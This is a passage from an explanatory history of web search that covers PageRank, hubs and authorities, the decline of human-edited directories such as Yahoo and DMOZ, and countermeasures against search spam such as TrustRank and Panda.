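The final scores for A, B and C, about 1.16, 0.64 and 1.19, satisfy the formula for all three pages at once. B receives half of A's score, so its score is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.58, or 0.64. C receives the other half of A's score and all of B's, so its score is 0.15 + 0.85 × (0.58 + 0.64), or 1.19. A receives all of C's score, so its score is 0.15 + 0.85 × 1.19, or 1.16. A and B have one incoming link each, so counting links would rank them equally. A scores nearly twice as much as B because its link comes from C, the highest-scoring page, which links only to A.

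Brin and Page also described the score through an imaginary "random surfer", who starts on a random page and keeps clicking links without ever going back, then gets bored and starts again on another random page. The surfer visits pages with high PageRanks most often. With d at 0.85, the surfer follows a link 85 percent of the time and jumps to a random page 15 percent of the time. (Brin and Page's text defines d as the chance of getting bored, but in their formula that chance is 1 − d. They also wrote that the scores add up to 1, but under their formula the scores add up to the number of pages, as long as every page has at least one outgoing link.) Dividing the three scores above by 3 gives the surfer's share of visits to each page, which is 39 percent for A, 21 percent for B and 40 percent for C.

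In one variation, the bored surfer always returns to one chosen page or group of pages. Brin and Page thought this could personalise the rankings and make it nearly impossible to mislead the system deliberately. Researchers later developed the idea as a defence against link farms, groups of pages that exist mainly to link to one another or to a customer's site.

The method needed little computing power. Brin and Page had mapped 518 million links, and a medium-sized workstation could compute PageRanks for 26 million pages in a few hours. It could do this before anyone searched, because a page has the same PageRank for every query.

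*When Experts Agree*, a paper on a rival ranking method, points out a weakness of PageRank, which alone cannot distinguish a page that is respected in general from one that is respected on the subject of the query. A famous site may have a page that mentions a subject on which the site has no standing. In the prototype, a study of how phone calls distract drivers came first for "cellular phone" because of its PageRank, though it may have been less useful to someone who wanted to buy a phone. Brin and Page liked this result, and remarked that a search engine that sold phone advertisements would have trouble justifying it to its advertisers.

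### Anchor text

Google matched queries to pages partly through anchor text, the clickable words of a link. Most search engines of the time associated those words only with the page that contained the link. Google also associated them with the page the link pointed to, so if many people linked to Netscape with the words "web browser", Netscape's home page could match that query without containing the phrase. The idea came from the World Wide Web Worm, a 1994 search engine. Brin and Page indexed 259 million anchors from their 24 million pages, or almost 11 per page.

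Anchor text let Google return pages and email addresses that it had not crawled. Its first result for "bill clinton" was a page it had not downloaded and had no title for, and its fifth was an email address. In principle, it could return a page that had never existed if enough people linked to the address.

Anchor text works like a Yahoo surfer's one-line description of a site. It is usually shorter and often careless, but many people write it, and the site's owner does not control most of it.

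Google's prototype scored each matching page on several kinds of evidence. Query words counted for more in the title, in anchor text or in larger type than in ordinary text, and also when they were close together. Repeating a word raised the score at first, but the benefit soon tapered off, so a hundredth repetition added nothing. Google then combined this score with the page's PageRank.

### Hubs and authorities

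Kleinberg approached the same problem by starting from the reader's query. He first tried the simplest use of links, which was to count them. For the query "java", he took the top 200 pages from AltaVista, added the pages that they linked to and pages that linked to them, and ranked this larger set by the number of incoming links from within it. The top two results were good, a directory of Java programs and the home page of Sun's Java division. Five of the next six had nothing to do with Java. They included advertisements for Caribbean holidays, a Swiss internet consultancy and the front page of Amazon, all of which had many incoming links of every sort.

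Jon Kleinberg noticed that the good pages on a subject are not only popular but also tend to have links from the same pages. He called the good pages authorities, and the pages that link to many of them hubs. A good hub links to many good authorities, and a good authority has links from many good hubs.

Each page gets an authority score, which is the sum of the hub scores of the pages that link to it, and a hub score, which is the sum of the authority scores of the pages it links to. All scores start at 1, and the program updates the two sets in turn. Suppose three hobbyists' lists each link to the same two Java sites, while four unrelated pages each link only to a travel agency. In the first round, each authority score equals a plain count of incoming links, so the agency leads with 4 to each Java site's 3. Each hobbyist's list then gets a hub score of 3 + 3, or 6, while each page that links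 to the agency gets 4. In the second round, each Java site scores 3 × 6, or 18, and the agency scores 4 × 4, or 16.

| Round | Each Java site | Travel agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 18 | 16 |
| 3 | 108 | 64 |
| 4 | 648 | 256 |

The gap keeps widening because each hobbyist's list gains from both Java sites. Kleinberg rescaled the scores after each round to keep them small, which does not change their ratios. He also deleted links between pages on the same site, since most of those links only help readers move around the site.

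On the real query, the top five pages were all about Java, and the holiday and consultancy pages were no longer among them. For the query "web browsers", the method found the home pages of Mosaic, Netscape and Internet Explorer, none of which were among the 200 pages AltaVista had supplied.

Kleinberg called the directory lists in Yahoo and the WWW Virtual Library high-quality hub pages and suggested them as benchmarks for his results. Unlike PageRank, his method gives a page credit for the quality of its own links. An excellent list that nobody links to has the minimum PageRank score, but Kleinberg's method would rate it highly as a hub. His method was slower, because his program had to gather and analyse a few thousand pages for each new query.

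It also needed a broad subject. When a query was too specific, the densest cluster of links often belonged to a more general topic, and the results drifted towards that topic. Link analysis therefore did little for the obscure questions that Brin and Page had criticised human lists for failing to cover. Answering those questions still depended on matching words, which works better when few pages match.

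### Tests against editors and keywords

Brin and Page reported that in their own experience Google was better than the major commercial engines for most searches, but they did not test its results on users. They printed its results for "bill clinton", several of which came from the White House's site. Most of the major engines returned nothing from that site. Because Brin and Page chose this single query themselves, it illustrates the method but does not show how well it works in general.

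Researchers at IBM's Almaden laboratory, where Kleinberg had been a visiting scientist, made a more direct comparison with human editors. In *Automatic resource compilation by analyzing hyperlink structure and associated text*, Chakrabarti, Dom and colleagues presented ARC (Automatic Resource Compiler), a program meant to produce the kind of list that Yahoo's staff compiled by hand. It combined Kleinberg's scores with anchor text, giving a link more weight if words from the topic appeared within 50 bytes of it (about 50 characters). To choose that distance, they measured how far each link to Yahoo was from the nearest use of the word "Yahoo" on more than 5,000 pages. The word was in the link itself in 77 percent of cases and within 50 bytes in 97 percent.

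After five rounds of scoring, ARC printed its 15 best hubs and 15 best authorities without any human editing. Chakrabarti and colleagues picked 28 topics, including cheese, Shakespeare, lyme disease, mutual funds and the Gulf war, and asked volunteers to compare ARC's lists with those of Yahoo and Infoseek, whose lists were compiled partly by people and partly automatically. Each volunteer took one or two topics, spent 15 to 30 minutes exploring the web starting from the three lists, and scored each list out of ten for accuracy, coverage and overall quality.

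The volunteers returned 54 records covering 27 of the topics. On average, ARC's overall scores were about level with Infoseek's and reasonably close to Yahoo's. It did worse on coverage, where Chakrabarti and colleagues admitted that matching the other two was a challenge. Its best topics were cheese, alcoholism and Zen Buddhism, which had less material on the web. Its worst topics included affirmative action and mutual funds, for which people had already compiled many careful lists by hand.

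The volunteers knew which list came from which source. Chakrabarti and colleagues chose not to disguise the sources because they would have had to remove Yahoo's line or two about each site, which would have been unfair to Yahoo. ARC's lists had no descriptions, and some entries lacked even a title, so part of its deficit may have come from presentation. The volunteers' most common request was for better presentation, including short summaries like those from Yahoo and Infoseek. But Chakrabarti and colleagues thank 47 evaluators by name, some of them computer scientists, and people who know that a colleague built one of the three lists may be generous to it. These biases would have opposite effects on ARC's ratings, and nobody can tell from 54 records which was stronger.

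Each topic had only two raters, so if one of them changed a score by two points, the topic's average moved by a full point. The results for cheese or mutual funds therefore mean very little on their own. The overall averages are steadier and make it unlikely that ARC's lists were useless or that Yahoo's were far better, but they cannot show that the two were equally good. Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote that the loss in quality was "not significant", which is more than a study of this size can establish. The study's main contribution was to show that a program with no editors could produce a list on a broad subject that people found usable.

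The IBM group later ran a larger test in which 37 people graded pages on 26 topics without knowing which list each page came from. A refined version of the group's program scored higher than Yahoo on half the topics and lower on 19 percent, with no clear difference on the rest. Because Yahoo listed sites alphabetically, the researchers compared the program's ten best pages with ten taken at random from Yahoo's list, and this favoured the program. Hiding the source also removed Yahoo's descriptions. The test is good evidence that links could pick out strong pages, but weaker evidence that readers would have preferred the program's lists to Yahoo's.

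Independent tests suggested that the gain from links was narrower than the early papers implied. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), many research groups ran the same queries on the same documents, and central judges assessed the results without knowing which system had produced them. Craswell (2002), who helped coordinate TREC's web experiments, reported that links did not improve the relevance of results in the tests from 1999 to 2001. Links did help with finding a particular organisation's home page, a task that full-text search did badly. The lack of improvement in relevance may be partly because a relevance test can count every page on the subject as a success, while Brin and Page wanted only the very best ones.

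### Where the judgement came from

Linking to a page is a small act of selection. Kleinberg assumed that anyone who linked to a page had "in some measure conferred authority" on it. He knew that many links, such as advertisements and links back to a menu, confer none, but he expected that across enough links the real recommendations would outweigh the rest.

Link analysis could group pages much as an editor would. Kleinberg started with pages that linked to Honda's home page and ran his method on the pages around them. The top ten results were Toyota, Honda, Ford, BMW, Volvo, Saturn, Nissan, Audi, Dodge and Chrysler. Yahoo's users found a company's competitors by clicking on the heading above its name, and Kleinberg's method produced the same kind of category without anyone at a search company compiling it. Comparing the words on these home pages would not have worked, because many consisted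 almost entirely of pictures. The grouping came from people who had listed car makers together on their own pages.

Another of his queries was "abortion", a subject on which Yahoo's surfers had argued over what to call the two sides. A further calculation separated the results into pages supporting abortion rights and pages opposing them, without needing a name for either group. This worked because each side linked mostly to its own pages.

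Google's rankings relied on human work that the company did not pay for. If each of the 518 million links in its map took ten seconds to make, together they took roughly 1.4 million hours, or about ten years' work for Yahoo's 70 surfers. The figure for deliberate choices is lower, because many links came from templates and menus.

Every new site gave Yahoo's staff more work, but new pages with links also gave link analysis more evidence. Kleinberg saw signs that his method became more reliable as the number of pages on a subject increased. If the web had grown more slowly, directories would have kept up more easily, but search engines would also have had fewer links to count. The effects of growth and better algorithms on directories therefore cannot be cleanly separated.

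Link analysis also depended on people continuing to choose which pages to link to, and editors' choices were among its most valuable links. Brin and Page explained that a page with just one link might still be worth reading if that link came from Yahoo's front page, because Yahoo would probably not have linked to a poor or broken page. ARC may have relied on Yahoo as well. It drew on pages that linked to its starting set, which could have included Yahoo's lists on the same topics, in which case ARC was partly competing with its own source. Google's list of airlines depended even more directly on volunteers, since it only reordered sites they had already chosen.

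Brin and Page also relied on human judgement to tune the system. They called finding the right weights for titles, anchor text and other factors "something of a black art". Trusted users could grade all the results of a search, and when Brin and Page changed the formula, they checked the effect on every graded search.

Brin and Page were optimistic that a central index could keep up with the web, because people can type or speak only a limited amount while computers keep improving. They estimated that everything Americans wrote in a year came to about 850 terabytes. If computing power continued to double every 18 months, then within 15 years a small company could afford to index all of it. They noted that there could also be "an infinite amount of machine generated content", but thought that indexing what people wrote would be tremendously useful by itself.

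## Why the directories closed, 2000–2017

When its directory could not answer a search, Yahoo always passed the search to an outside engine. It used Open Text first, then AltaVista from mid-1996, Inktomi from mid-1998 and Google from 2000, according to ClickZ's *Yahoo! Renews With Google, Changes Results*. In the release announcing the Google contract, Yahoo's president, Jeff Mallett, still called the directory "critical", and Sergey Brin said Google's results complemented it.

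Google, meanwhile, added a directory to its search engine on March 15, 2000, when it launched the edition of the Open Directory that put American Airlines above Adria Airways (Google, 2000). People could search the full text of the listed sites, while other directories searched only titles and descriptions. Google also put links to matching categories above its ordinary search results. In October it announced that Netscape had rebuilt its search page on the Open Directory, which by then had more than two million sites, and had kept Google as its search partner (Google, 2000).

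Until October 2002, a Yahoo search for "cars" showed all of the editors' listings before any of Google's results. Yahoo then merged the two into one list. ClickZ tried 30 queries and found only three for which Yahoo's results differed radically from Google's. Sites from the directory kept the title and description an editor had written, with a link to their category, but a program now ranked them. In Search Engine Land's *The Yahoo Directory* (2014), Sullivan called the change the start of the directory's "long, slow-death".

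In March 2004 Google moved its directory from its home page to a page of lesser-known services. Yahoo removed the links to directory categories from its search results in March 2007, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Web Directories*. Google closed its directory in July 2011. In a notice reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Kills Google Directory, Says Web Search Is Faster*, Google told visitors that web search was "the fastest way to find the information you need on the web". In September 2014 Yahoo announced that it would retire its directory at the end of the year. The announcement was one short paragraph in a post that also covered the closing of two other services.

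AOL had owned the Open Directory, by then usually called DMOZ, since it bought Netscape. It closed the directory on March 17, 2017, three days later than planned (Sullivan, 2017, *DMOZ has officially closed after nearly 19 years*). The editors kept a copy and relaunched it as Curlie. According to a librarian's assessment, Georgia State University's *Does the Open Directory Project in its current form still deserve* (2018), Curlie was only partly working in February 2018. Nobody had been able to edit the directory for ten months, and Curlie had inherited DMOZ's patchy coverage.

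### Causes that came after the readers had left

The Yahoo Directory stayed open for 12 years after Yahoo stopped putting it first, and Google's directory for seven years after Google took it off the home page. The closing dates are therefore weak evidence of why people stopped using directories. ClickZ reported that by October 2002 people spent more than twice as many hours searching on Google as on Yahoo, although each site reached about 30 percent of Americans who searched. This shift began before Yahoo stopped putting its editors' listings first in the autumn of 2002. Google's speed and plain page may have attracted some of those people.

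Wikipedia was not the original cause, since it opened in January 2001 and was still small in 2002, but it took over part of a directory's job. A Wikipedia article explains its subject and puts the links at the end, so readers can learn about the subject without following any of them. Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger named the Open Directory's community as an inspiration, according to Motherboard's *AOL Is Mysteriously Shutting Down the 19-Year-Old Community That Inspired Wikipedia* (2017).

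A commenter on SEO Book's *DMOZ Shut Down* thought that Wikipedia had attracted volunteers who might otherwise have joined something like DMOZ. The commenter also argued that Wikipedia coped better with people begging for links, because its articles were worth reading without them, and that a network of articles worked better than a hierarchy of headings. This is a plausible reason why DMOZ never recovered, but the commenter gave no figures on how many volunteers chose Wikipedia over DMOZ.

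The directories' owners neglected them. In October 2006 DMOZ's main server failed, and editors could not work on the directory for two months. *DMOZ dead* (2006), a blog post from that November, said the form for submitting sites had been down for at least a month and nobody seemed to care. According to a Search Engine Roundtable headline, Google went 19 months without updating its copy of the directory, until August 2007. By 2009 Yahoo had stopped billing some of the site owners who paid for listings in its directory. AOL gave DMOZ's editors no reason when it decided to close the directory.

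Most of these lapses came after 2002 and seem to have resulted from falling use. Yahoo is a partial exception, because by Sherman's account its directory was already languishing in 1997. According to the former surfer who wrote the KQED article, Yahoo's product managers disliked that the directory's links sent visitors away, and the company kept moving the directory down its home page to make room for its own news, sport and finance services. But search results also send visitors away, and Yahoo gave them more space.

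Payment for listings changed the purpose of directories. According to a later account by Search Engine Roundtable, Yahoo began charging the owners of newly submitted sites an annual fee in January 2002. The fee, about $300, paid for a review but did not guarantee a listing. In *Google & Yahoo*, a message to a mailing list for web developers, Heilman (2002) complained that his company had paid the fee and done well in Yahoo's results until Yahoo began returning the same results as Google. A participant in WebmasterWorld (2002), a forum for site owners, had the impression that these fees earned Yahoo little compared with the search advertisements supplied by another company, Overture.

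Owners had a second reason to pay. ClickZ thought that Google probably ranked a page higher if Yahoo listed it, so a listing could be worth having even if nobody browsed the category. By 2011, according to Search Engine Watch's *Google Directory Has Been Shut Down*, people valued directories mainly for the effect of their links on search rank. This gave editors less reason to volunteer, because their reviews benefited site owners more than readers.

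Charging for listings cannot be the main cause either, because the Open Directory never charged and lost its readers too. Selling reviews may have made Yahoo's directory less useful to people looking for non-commercial sites, but the October 2002 change came only nine months after Yahoo introduced the annual fee.

The British academic directory Intute is a useful comparison because it had expert selectors, public funding and no paid listings. It grew out of subject lists of good websites that British universities had compiled since the 1990s. JISC, which pays for digital services in British higher education, renewed Intute's grant in 2007 and gave it five years to find other income. micheladrien (2009), a law librarian's blog, quotes JISC's later decision that without such income Intute would not be viable beyond July 2010.

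*Intute Reflections at the End of an Era*, by Joyce, Kerr and other Intute staff, describes search engine dominance, economic instability and pressure to show value for money. In a passage quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, they called human selection and description "a costly model". The recession makes Intute an imperfect test, since a cheaper service might have survived it, but its closure suggests that a directory could lose its support even without careless owners or paid listings.

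### Growth, and the choice to list sites

The Open Directory's milestones allow a test of the claim that the web simply outgrew the editors. The table gives net growth, after deletions.

| Period | Net new listings | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| April 1999 – mid-2000 | 1,070,000 | about 70,000 |
| August 2000 – November 2001 | 1,000,000 | about 66,000 |
| November 2001 – December 2003 | 1,000,000 | about 41,000 |
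| December 2003 – April 2013 | 1,170,000 | about 10,000 |

Net additions to DMOZ fell by about 85 percent. The web's growth alone doesn't explain this, because volunteers who were simply outpaced should have kept adding sites at the same rate. Some of the fall probably reflects upkeep, which took more of the editors' time as the directory grew. But the number of active editors also looks low. DMOZ had about 7,300 in August 2006, with at least 550 listings for each, although 75,000 people had contributed to it by the following spring.

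The slowdown began after Google had become popular, which is consistent with volunteers losing interest in a directory that fewer people used. By 2004 site owners often complained that the project was behind on submissions, so readers also had more reason to leave. The loss of volunteers and the loss of readers reinforced each other, and totals like these cannot show which came first.

Directories listed whole sites, which made them poor at answering specific searches. ClickZ searched the old Yahoo for "gluten free pancake recipes" and found one listing from the editors and nearly 3,000 pages from Google. A recipe usually occupies one page of a larger cookery site, and an editor who described that site in 25 words had no room to mention it. Twice as many editors would have listed more cookery sites, but their descriptions would still have left out the recipe. SEO Book adds that a site is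 too large a unit to judge, because good sites span several subjects and contain some bad pages.

But listing pages would have multiplied the editors' work, since the average server in the 1999 survey held 289 pages. The Open Directory tried listing pages on a small scale by letting staff at companies such as CNN and *Rolling Stone* add individual pages from their own sites. In January 2008 its editors removed all the links to CNN articles because they were out of date and not worth the effort to maintain. Directories listed sites partly because they could not have kept up with pages, so this explanation also depends on the size of the web, though much less on how fast it was growing.

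A directory's smaller size could be an advantage on a broad subject. O'Reilly's *Browse the Google Directory*, from a guide to using Google, gives the example of a search for "Korean War", which returned 1.5 million pages on the web and about 2,830 results in the directory.

### What people did when they had both

Google offered search and a directory on the same site, with a tab for each, until it removed the directory's tab in 2004. Peter Norvig, Google's director of search quality, explained to Sullivan's trade site, Search Engine Watch, that Google had analysed what people used and that the directory "had become less popular over time" (*Google Loses Tabs In New Look, Gains Web Alerts & Personalized Search*, 2004). Shirky concluded from the same episode that when people had both search and categories, fewer and fewer used categories to find things.

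This is the best evidence that readers preferred search. Google's edition lost ground even though it ranked sites by importance, which avoided the alphabetical lists that Brin had called tedious, and let readers search by keyword instead of guessing a heading.

The comparison has flaws. Google published no figures, and most people who went to Google went there to search. Google's copy of the directory was also sometimes out of date. In October 2003 the blogger Dave Winer complained that a category in Google's edition omitted his blogging tools, although the Open Directory's own page listed them. A falling share of visitors also does not show why they preferred search. Norvig's explanation was that directory structures get harder to use as the web grows, which would make growth an indirect cause.

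Some experienced searchers still found directories useful. In a WebmasterWorld thread (2011), a teacher of research writing asked why Google had removed one of the best tools for getting past commercial pages. That July, a professional searcher wrote in RBA's *Google axes Google Directory and to close Labs* that they had once taken up DMOZ because Yahoo had stopped updating its own directory, but had not used it for several years. DMOZ kept some readers. DMOZLive, which relaunched a copy of it in 2017, put its traffic at several million page views a week, but the company had an interest in reporting a large number.

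### Mind reading, fortune telling and the replies

Shirky complained that editors had to be mind readers and fortune tellers, which would explain why directories failed regardless of staffing. Cataloguers like to merge labels such as "movies", "film" and "cinema" so that everyone finds the same things. Shirky thought this lost information, because choosing "cinema" reveals something about a person's taste. Categories also go out of date. A book about Dresden is still about Dresden, but a librarian who filed it under East Germany was predicting that the country would last, and it ceased to exist in 1990.

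Shirky thought Yahoo had needlessly adopted a library's limits. Its Entertainment page listed Books and Literature only as a cross-link, because Yahoo held that the category "really" belonged under Humanities. Shirky asked what "really" could mean when a link can easily be placed in any category. Yahoo also allowed a web address to appear in no more than three places, partly to keep out spam.

Shirky expected tags to replace such schemes. A tag is any word that a person attaches to a link for their own later use. On Delicious, a site where people stored and shared bookmarks, 140 people had tagged one page "software" and 20 had tagged it "Windows", and nobody had to settle which was right. Shirky argued that carefully managed schemes get worse as they grow, because they cost more and force more people into one point of view, while tags improve because somebody is more likely to have chosen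 the word you would use.

In *Clay Shirky's Viewpoints are Overrated* (2005), the designer Peter Merholz (peterme) replied that Shirky had mistaken one poor kind of classification for all classification. Merholz also disliked hierarchies and thought Yahoo had used them badly. But library catalogues also have subject headings, and a book can have several. Readers can find Gray Brechin's *Imperial San Francisco*, on the environmental damage the city caused, under any of its subjects, even though the book has only one place on the shelf. Faceted classification, a long-established method, describes an item along several independent dimensions and doesn't assume that everything has a single place.

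His best example concerns synonyms. On Connotea, where scientists saved and tagged research papers, some people used "avian flu" and others "bird flu", so a researcher who looked under one tag missed papers tagged only with the other. A thesaurus can link the two terms without any loss to the scientist, because nobody's identity depends on the choice. One commenter replied that somebody still has to decide what goes into the thesaurus. Another argued in Shirky's defence that amateur labels are far cheaper than professional ones.

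Merholz also reported that when he wanted a burglar alarm, searching Google for "home security" returned many irrelevant results because the phrase has so many meanings, while Yahoo's directory listed highly relevant companies. This is a single search by someone who classifies things professionally, but it fits the earlier pattern in which directories did best on popular subjects.

Gene Smith, quoted at length in *Tags as ideology* (Wright, 2005), objected that Shirky treated tags as inevitable and so never had to show that they were better. Smith asked why hierarchies should be useless just because the whole web could not fit into one, when Amazon and Wikipedia both used categories.

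Shirky's critics were right about classification in general, but their remedies would not have saved the directories. Subject headings and facets require more decisions about each item, and Yahoo's surfers already had only a few minutes per submission. Shirky was right that people would stop browsing Yahoo's tree, but the directories' readers went to search engines rather than to the tags he expected. Google's searchable directory also weakens his explanation, because it removed most of the guessing about categories and people still chose to search the whole web.

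### Evans: lists and indexes

In *Curating the web*, a 2010 post on the end of Intute, the library researcher Lorcan Dempsey noticed that the idea behind Intute was coming back into fashion. He wrote that if the founders of Yahoo or Intute were starting again, they would probably say they were "curating" the web, and they would do it on blogs and social networks.

Five years later, the technology analyst Benedict Evans gave a reason for this in *Search, discovery and marketing*. He thought Yahoo's directory had worked well at 20,000 sites, as a bookshop does with 20,000 titles, but could not work at its peak of 3.2 million. A list recommends things, including some its readers would never have thought to look for. As its field grows, it becomes either too long to use or too incomplete to trust. An index of everything avoids that problem, but its users have to work out for themselves what is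 good and what to ask for.

So Google, in Evans's phrase, "moved the problem". People could now find whatever they already wanted, but they couldn't usefully search for "What should I read next?" He pointed out that Amazon had less than a third of the market for printed books after 20 years, and argued that this was partly because bookshops also help people discover what they want. Climateer Investing's *Lists are the new search* (2016) reprinted his tweet of December 18, 2015 on the idea: "All curation grows until it requires search. All search grows until it requires curation."

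The first half fits the directories, but Evans's picture of a list too long to scroll through does not, because readers saw one category at a time rather than all 3.2 million entries. Yahoo had about six listings per category in 1998, and DMOZ had about five in 2013, when it held 5.2 million sites under a million headings. Some categories were much more crowded, but on average the lists stayed short while the tree of headings grew. As Norvig said, readers had trouble reaching the right heading. Yahoo's directory also had only about 1.7 million listings in 2002, when Yahoo stopped putting them first, and it kept growing long afterward.

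Evans had less evidence for the second half. He pointed to start-ups that offered ten restaurants instead of Yelp's hundreds, and to music services that paid people to make playlists even though they had 30 million tracks and a search box. These companies thought people wanted shorter lists, but the examples do not show that people were giving up search. Evans's firm had also invested in two of the services he discussed.

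Evans also saw a difficulty in the alternation. In his essay *Lists are the new search*, which Climateer Investing had reprinted, he asked how anyone finds a good short list in the first place. A directory of lists grows like any other directory, so a site could be one of ten on a carefully chosen list, but that list could be one of a million. Apple addressed this by having people make the playlists and software match them to each listener's taste.

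Evans acknowledged that the lists might not need to grow. He recalled that supermarkets drove out small food shops in south London in the 1980s, and that new small shops later opened with better selection and service at higher prices. Many prospered, though they never became large chains.

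## Search spam and the hand-checked sites used against it, 2003–2022

Readers left the directories for search engines that ranked pages by their links, but by the early 2000s many of those links were fake. Kleinberg had treated a link as a recommendation, which worked while people had little to gain from linking. Once a high rank brought customers, site owners had a reason to make links that were not real recommendations. These links are one form of web spam, meaning pages or links made to gain an undeserved search rank.

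*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes tricks besides stuffing a page with hidden keywords. A seller of camera cases could set up thousands of web addresses with names like "buy-nikon-d100-d70-lens-case", all leading to the same computer, because many search engines gave extra weight to words in a site's name. Most people would recognise that trick at once. Links are harder to judge, because sites that repeatedly link to one another may belong to colleagues in the same field or to one spammer.

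### Link farms

A link farm exploits the minimum PageRank of 0.15, which a page has even if nobody links to it. A farm page whose only link goes to a target page adds 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.1275, to the target's score, so a spammer whose program writes 1,000 such pages adds 127.5. In the earlier example, a link from Yahoo's front page added 1.7, so this farm adds as much as 75 of those links.

The target gains more if it links back to the farm. Each farm page then has a score of 0.15 + 0.85 × T/1000, where T is the target's score, and passes 85 percent of that back to the target. Solving for T gives 460, about 3.6 times the score of about 128 that the same farm produces without the return links.

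Spammers also got links from honest people's sites. They posted links to their pages on unmoderated discussion boards. Some built a "honey pot", a site with something useful on it, such as a copy of the Unix manual, and hid links to their spam pages there. People who linked to the manual raised the rank of the spam pages.

Search companies employed staff to find spam pages, then stopped crawling those pages. Gyöngyi and colleagues thought this work critical but very expensive and slow. Brin and Page had made much the same complaint about directories.

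### TrustRank

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina were at Stanford, and Pedersen worked at Yahoo. Their method, TrustRank, relies on the fact that people who make good pages seldom link to bad ones. (The reverse does not hold, since spammers often link to good pages.) A person checks a small group of sites, called the seed set, and an algorithm spreads trust outwards from the good ones along their links. The formula is:

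t = αTt + (1 − α)d

Here t lists every page's trust score. T describes the links, and multiplying by it divides each page's score equally among the pages it links to. The number α is the damping factor, again 0.85. The list d holds the starting scores, which add up to 1. Ordinary PageRank gives every page the same starting score, while TrustRank gives one only to the seeds that a person has approved and starts every other page at zero. Brin and Page had suggested this variation in 1998, in which the bored surfer always returns to a chosen group of pages.

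If an expert approves 100 sites, each has an entry of 0.01 in d and a trust score of at least 0.15 × 0.01, or 0.0015. The farm pages have entries of zero and no links from trusted sites, so they score zero and pass no trust to the target, whether there are 1,000 of them or a million.

Under TrustRank, the spammer needs a link from a trusted site. An approved site with a score of 0.0015 and ten links, one of them to the target, passes it 0.85 × 0.0015/10, or about 0.00013. The farm can still multiply this trust through return links, but by at most the same factor of 3.6, however many pages it has. The spammer's result therefore depends on fooling people at trusted sites, which is slower than generating pages with a program.

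Gyöngyi and colleagues used an example web of seven pages to show how the method fails. An expert approved two pages, one of which linked by mistake to a spam page. The spam page scored 0.13, slightly more than a good page that scored 0.12. Another good page scored zero because the expert had not checked it and no page linked to it.

### From 31 million sites to 178

For a real test, they took the several billion pages that the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003 and grouped them into sites. Trust flows along links, so the most useful seeds are sites from which many others can be reached. To find these, they reversed every link and ran PageRank on the result. A site scored highly if it linked to many sites that in turn linked to many more.

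The top of this list was full of spam. Spammers had copied the entire Open Directory onto their own sites, either as a honey pot or to look like one of Kleinberg's hubs. To remove the spam, Gyöngyi and colleagues deleted every candidate that no major web directory listed. When they sampled the deleted sites, they found very few reputable ones.

| Step | Sites remaining |
|---|---|
| All sites in the AltaVista index | 31,003,946 |
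| Top candidates after reversing the links | 25,000 |
| Listed in a major web directory | about 7,900 |
| Checked by hand | 1,250 |
| Accepted as seeds | 178 |

Only about one in seven of the sites checked by hand became seeds. A seed had to be free of spam and belong to an identifiable institution, such as a university, government body or company, because institutional sites were less likely to deteriorate.

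The result was one seed for every 174,000 sites, a ratio that understates the human effort. The directories' editors had rejected or never listed about 17,000 of the 25,000 candidates, and nobody on the project had to examine most of those. TrustRank needed few expert checks partly because volunteers and Yahoo's staff had already done a great deal of checking.

### Testing it

Gyöngyi and colleagues ranked all the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 groups with equal total scores. The first group held 86 sites and the last held 5 million. They took 50 sites at random from each and classified them by hand. After they removed sites that were dead, empty, duplicates or impossible to judge, 748 remained, and 135 of those were spam.

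PageRank ranked some spam sites near the top. Almost 20 percent of the usable sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, as were half of those in the ninth and tenth groups. Regrouping the sites by TrustRank, with the groups kept the same size, left virtually no spam in the first five groups. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell by seven groups on average, while good sites mostly stayed about where they were.

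TrustRank helped most at the top of the list, where readers look, and only modestly lower down. Of the sample sites in its first ten groups, 86 percent were good, but so were 82 percent of the whole sample, so choosing sites at random would have done nearly as well. Those ten groups held only 55 percent of the good sites.

The individual percentages come from groups of at most 50 sites, so "almost 20 percent" is fewer than ten sites. Gyöngyi also classified the sites himself, because experts at the search companies had no time to do it. He spent some time watching those experts work and then tried to apply their standards, and the paper acknowledges the risk of bias. The sharp drop in spam at the top is probably too large for bias to explain by itself, but the test measured only spam, not whether people searching would have found better answers.

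More than 13 million of the sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank gave them all a trust score of zero. A good writer's new site with no links to it got the same score as a spam page with none, although a directory editor could have told them apart by reading both.

The choice of seeds also favoured some subjects. Wu, Goel and Davison, in *Topical TrustRank*, noted that if the seed set contains more sports sites than sites about image processing, pages about sports collect more trust. A spammer who fools one sports site may then outrank honest pages about image processing. They took their seeds from the Open Directory and a Swiss directory, calculated a separate trust score for each subject heading and combined the scores. Their best version left 43.1 percent less spam among the top-ranked sites than TrustRank did. They warned that directories contained some spam too, and that a spammer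 could take over the expired address of a listed site and inherit its trust.

Directories were still useful to search engines years after most readers had stopped browsing them. *Web Search*, a textbook chapter, suggests that a search engine could give a higher starting score to sites chosen by its own editors or by the Open Directory's volunteers. Google's 2015 patent *Producing a ranking for pages using distances in a web-link graph* describes the simple PageRank equation as vulnerable to manipulation and sets out a way to rank pages by their distance from a set of seed pages. According to a commentary archived by deepakness, the patent's two examples of good seeds were the *New York Times* and Google's edition of the Open Directory. Companies patent many methods they never use, so the patent doesn't show that Google ranked pages this way.

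### Content farms and Panda

TrustRank works against sites that no trusted site links to, but content farms published articles written by people, on sites that honest people might link to. They paid freelancers very little to write quickly about popular Google search topics, so that the articles would appear in the results and earn advertising money. Hyung-Jin Kim, a Google engineer, recalled that farms paid students 50 cents an article and published thousands of articles on each topic, according to notes published as the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). Kim started Google's page quality team around 2008 in response to the farms.

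The largest of these companies was Demand Media, which owned the how-to site eHow. It went public in early 2011 at a value of more than $1.5 billion, according to an interview broadcast by WNYC Studios. eWeek described eHow as a mixture of solid and poor material. Methods that score whole sites have trouble with such a mixture, because links to the good articles can also help the bad ones.

By February 2011 there had been "an extraordinary amount of complaining" about Google's results (Fortune, 2011). On February 24 Google announced a ranking change, later known as Panda, that lowered the rank of sites that copied from others or were not very useful. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) reported that the change noticeably altered the results of 11.8 percent of queries in the United States, a figure that does not show how many sites lost rank.

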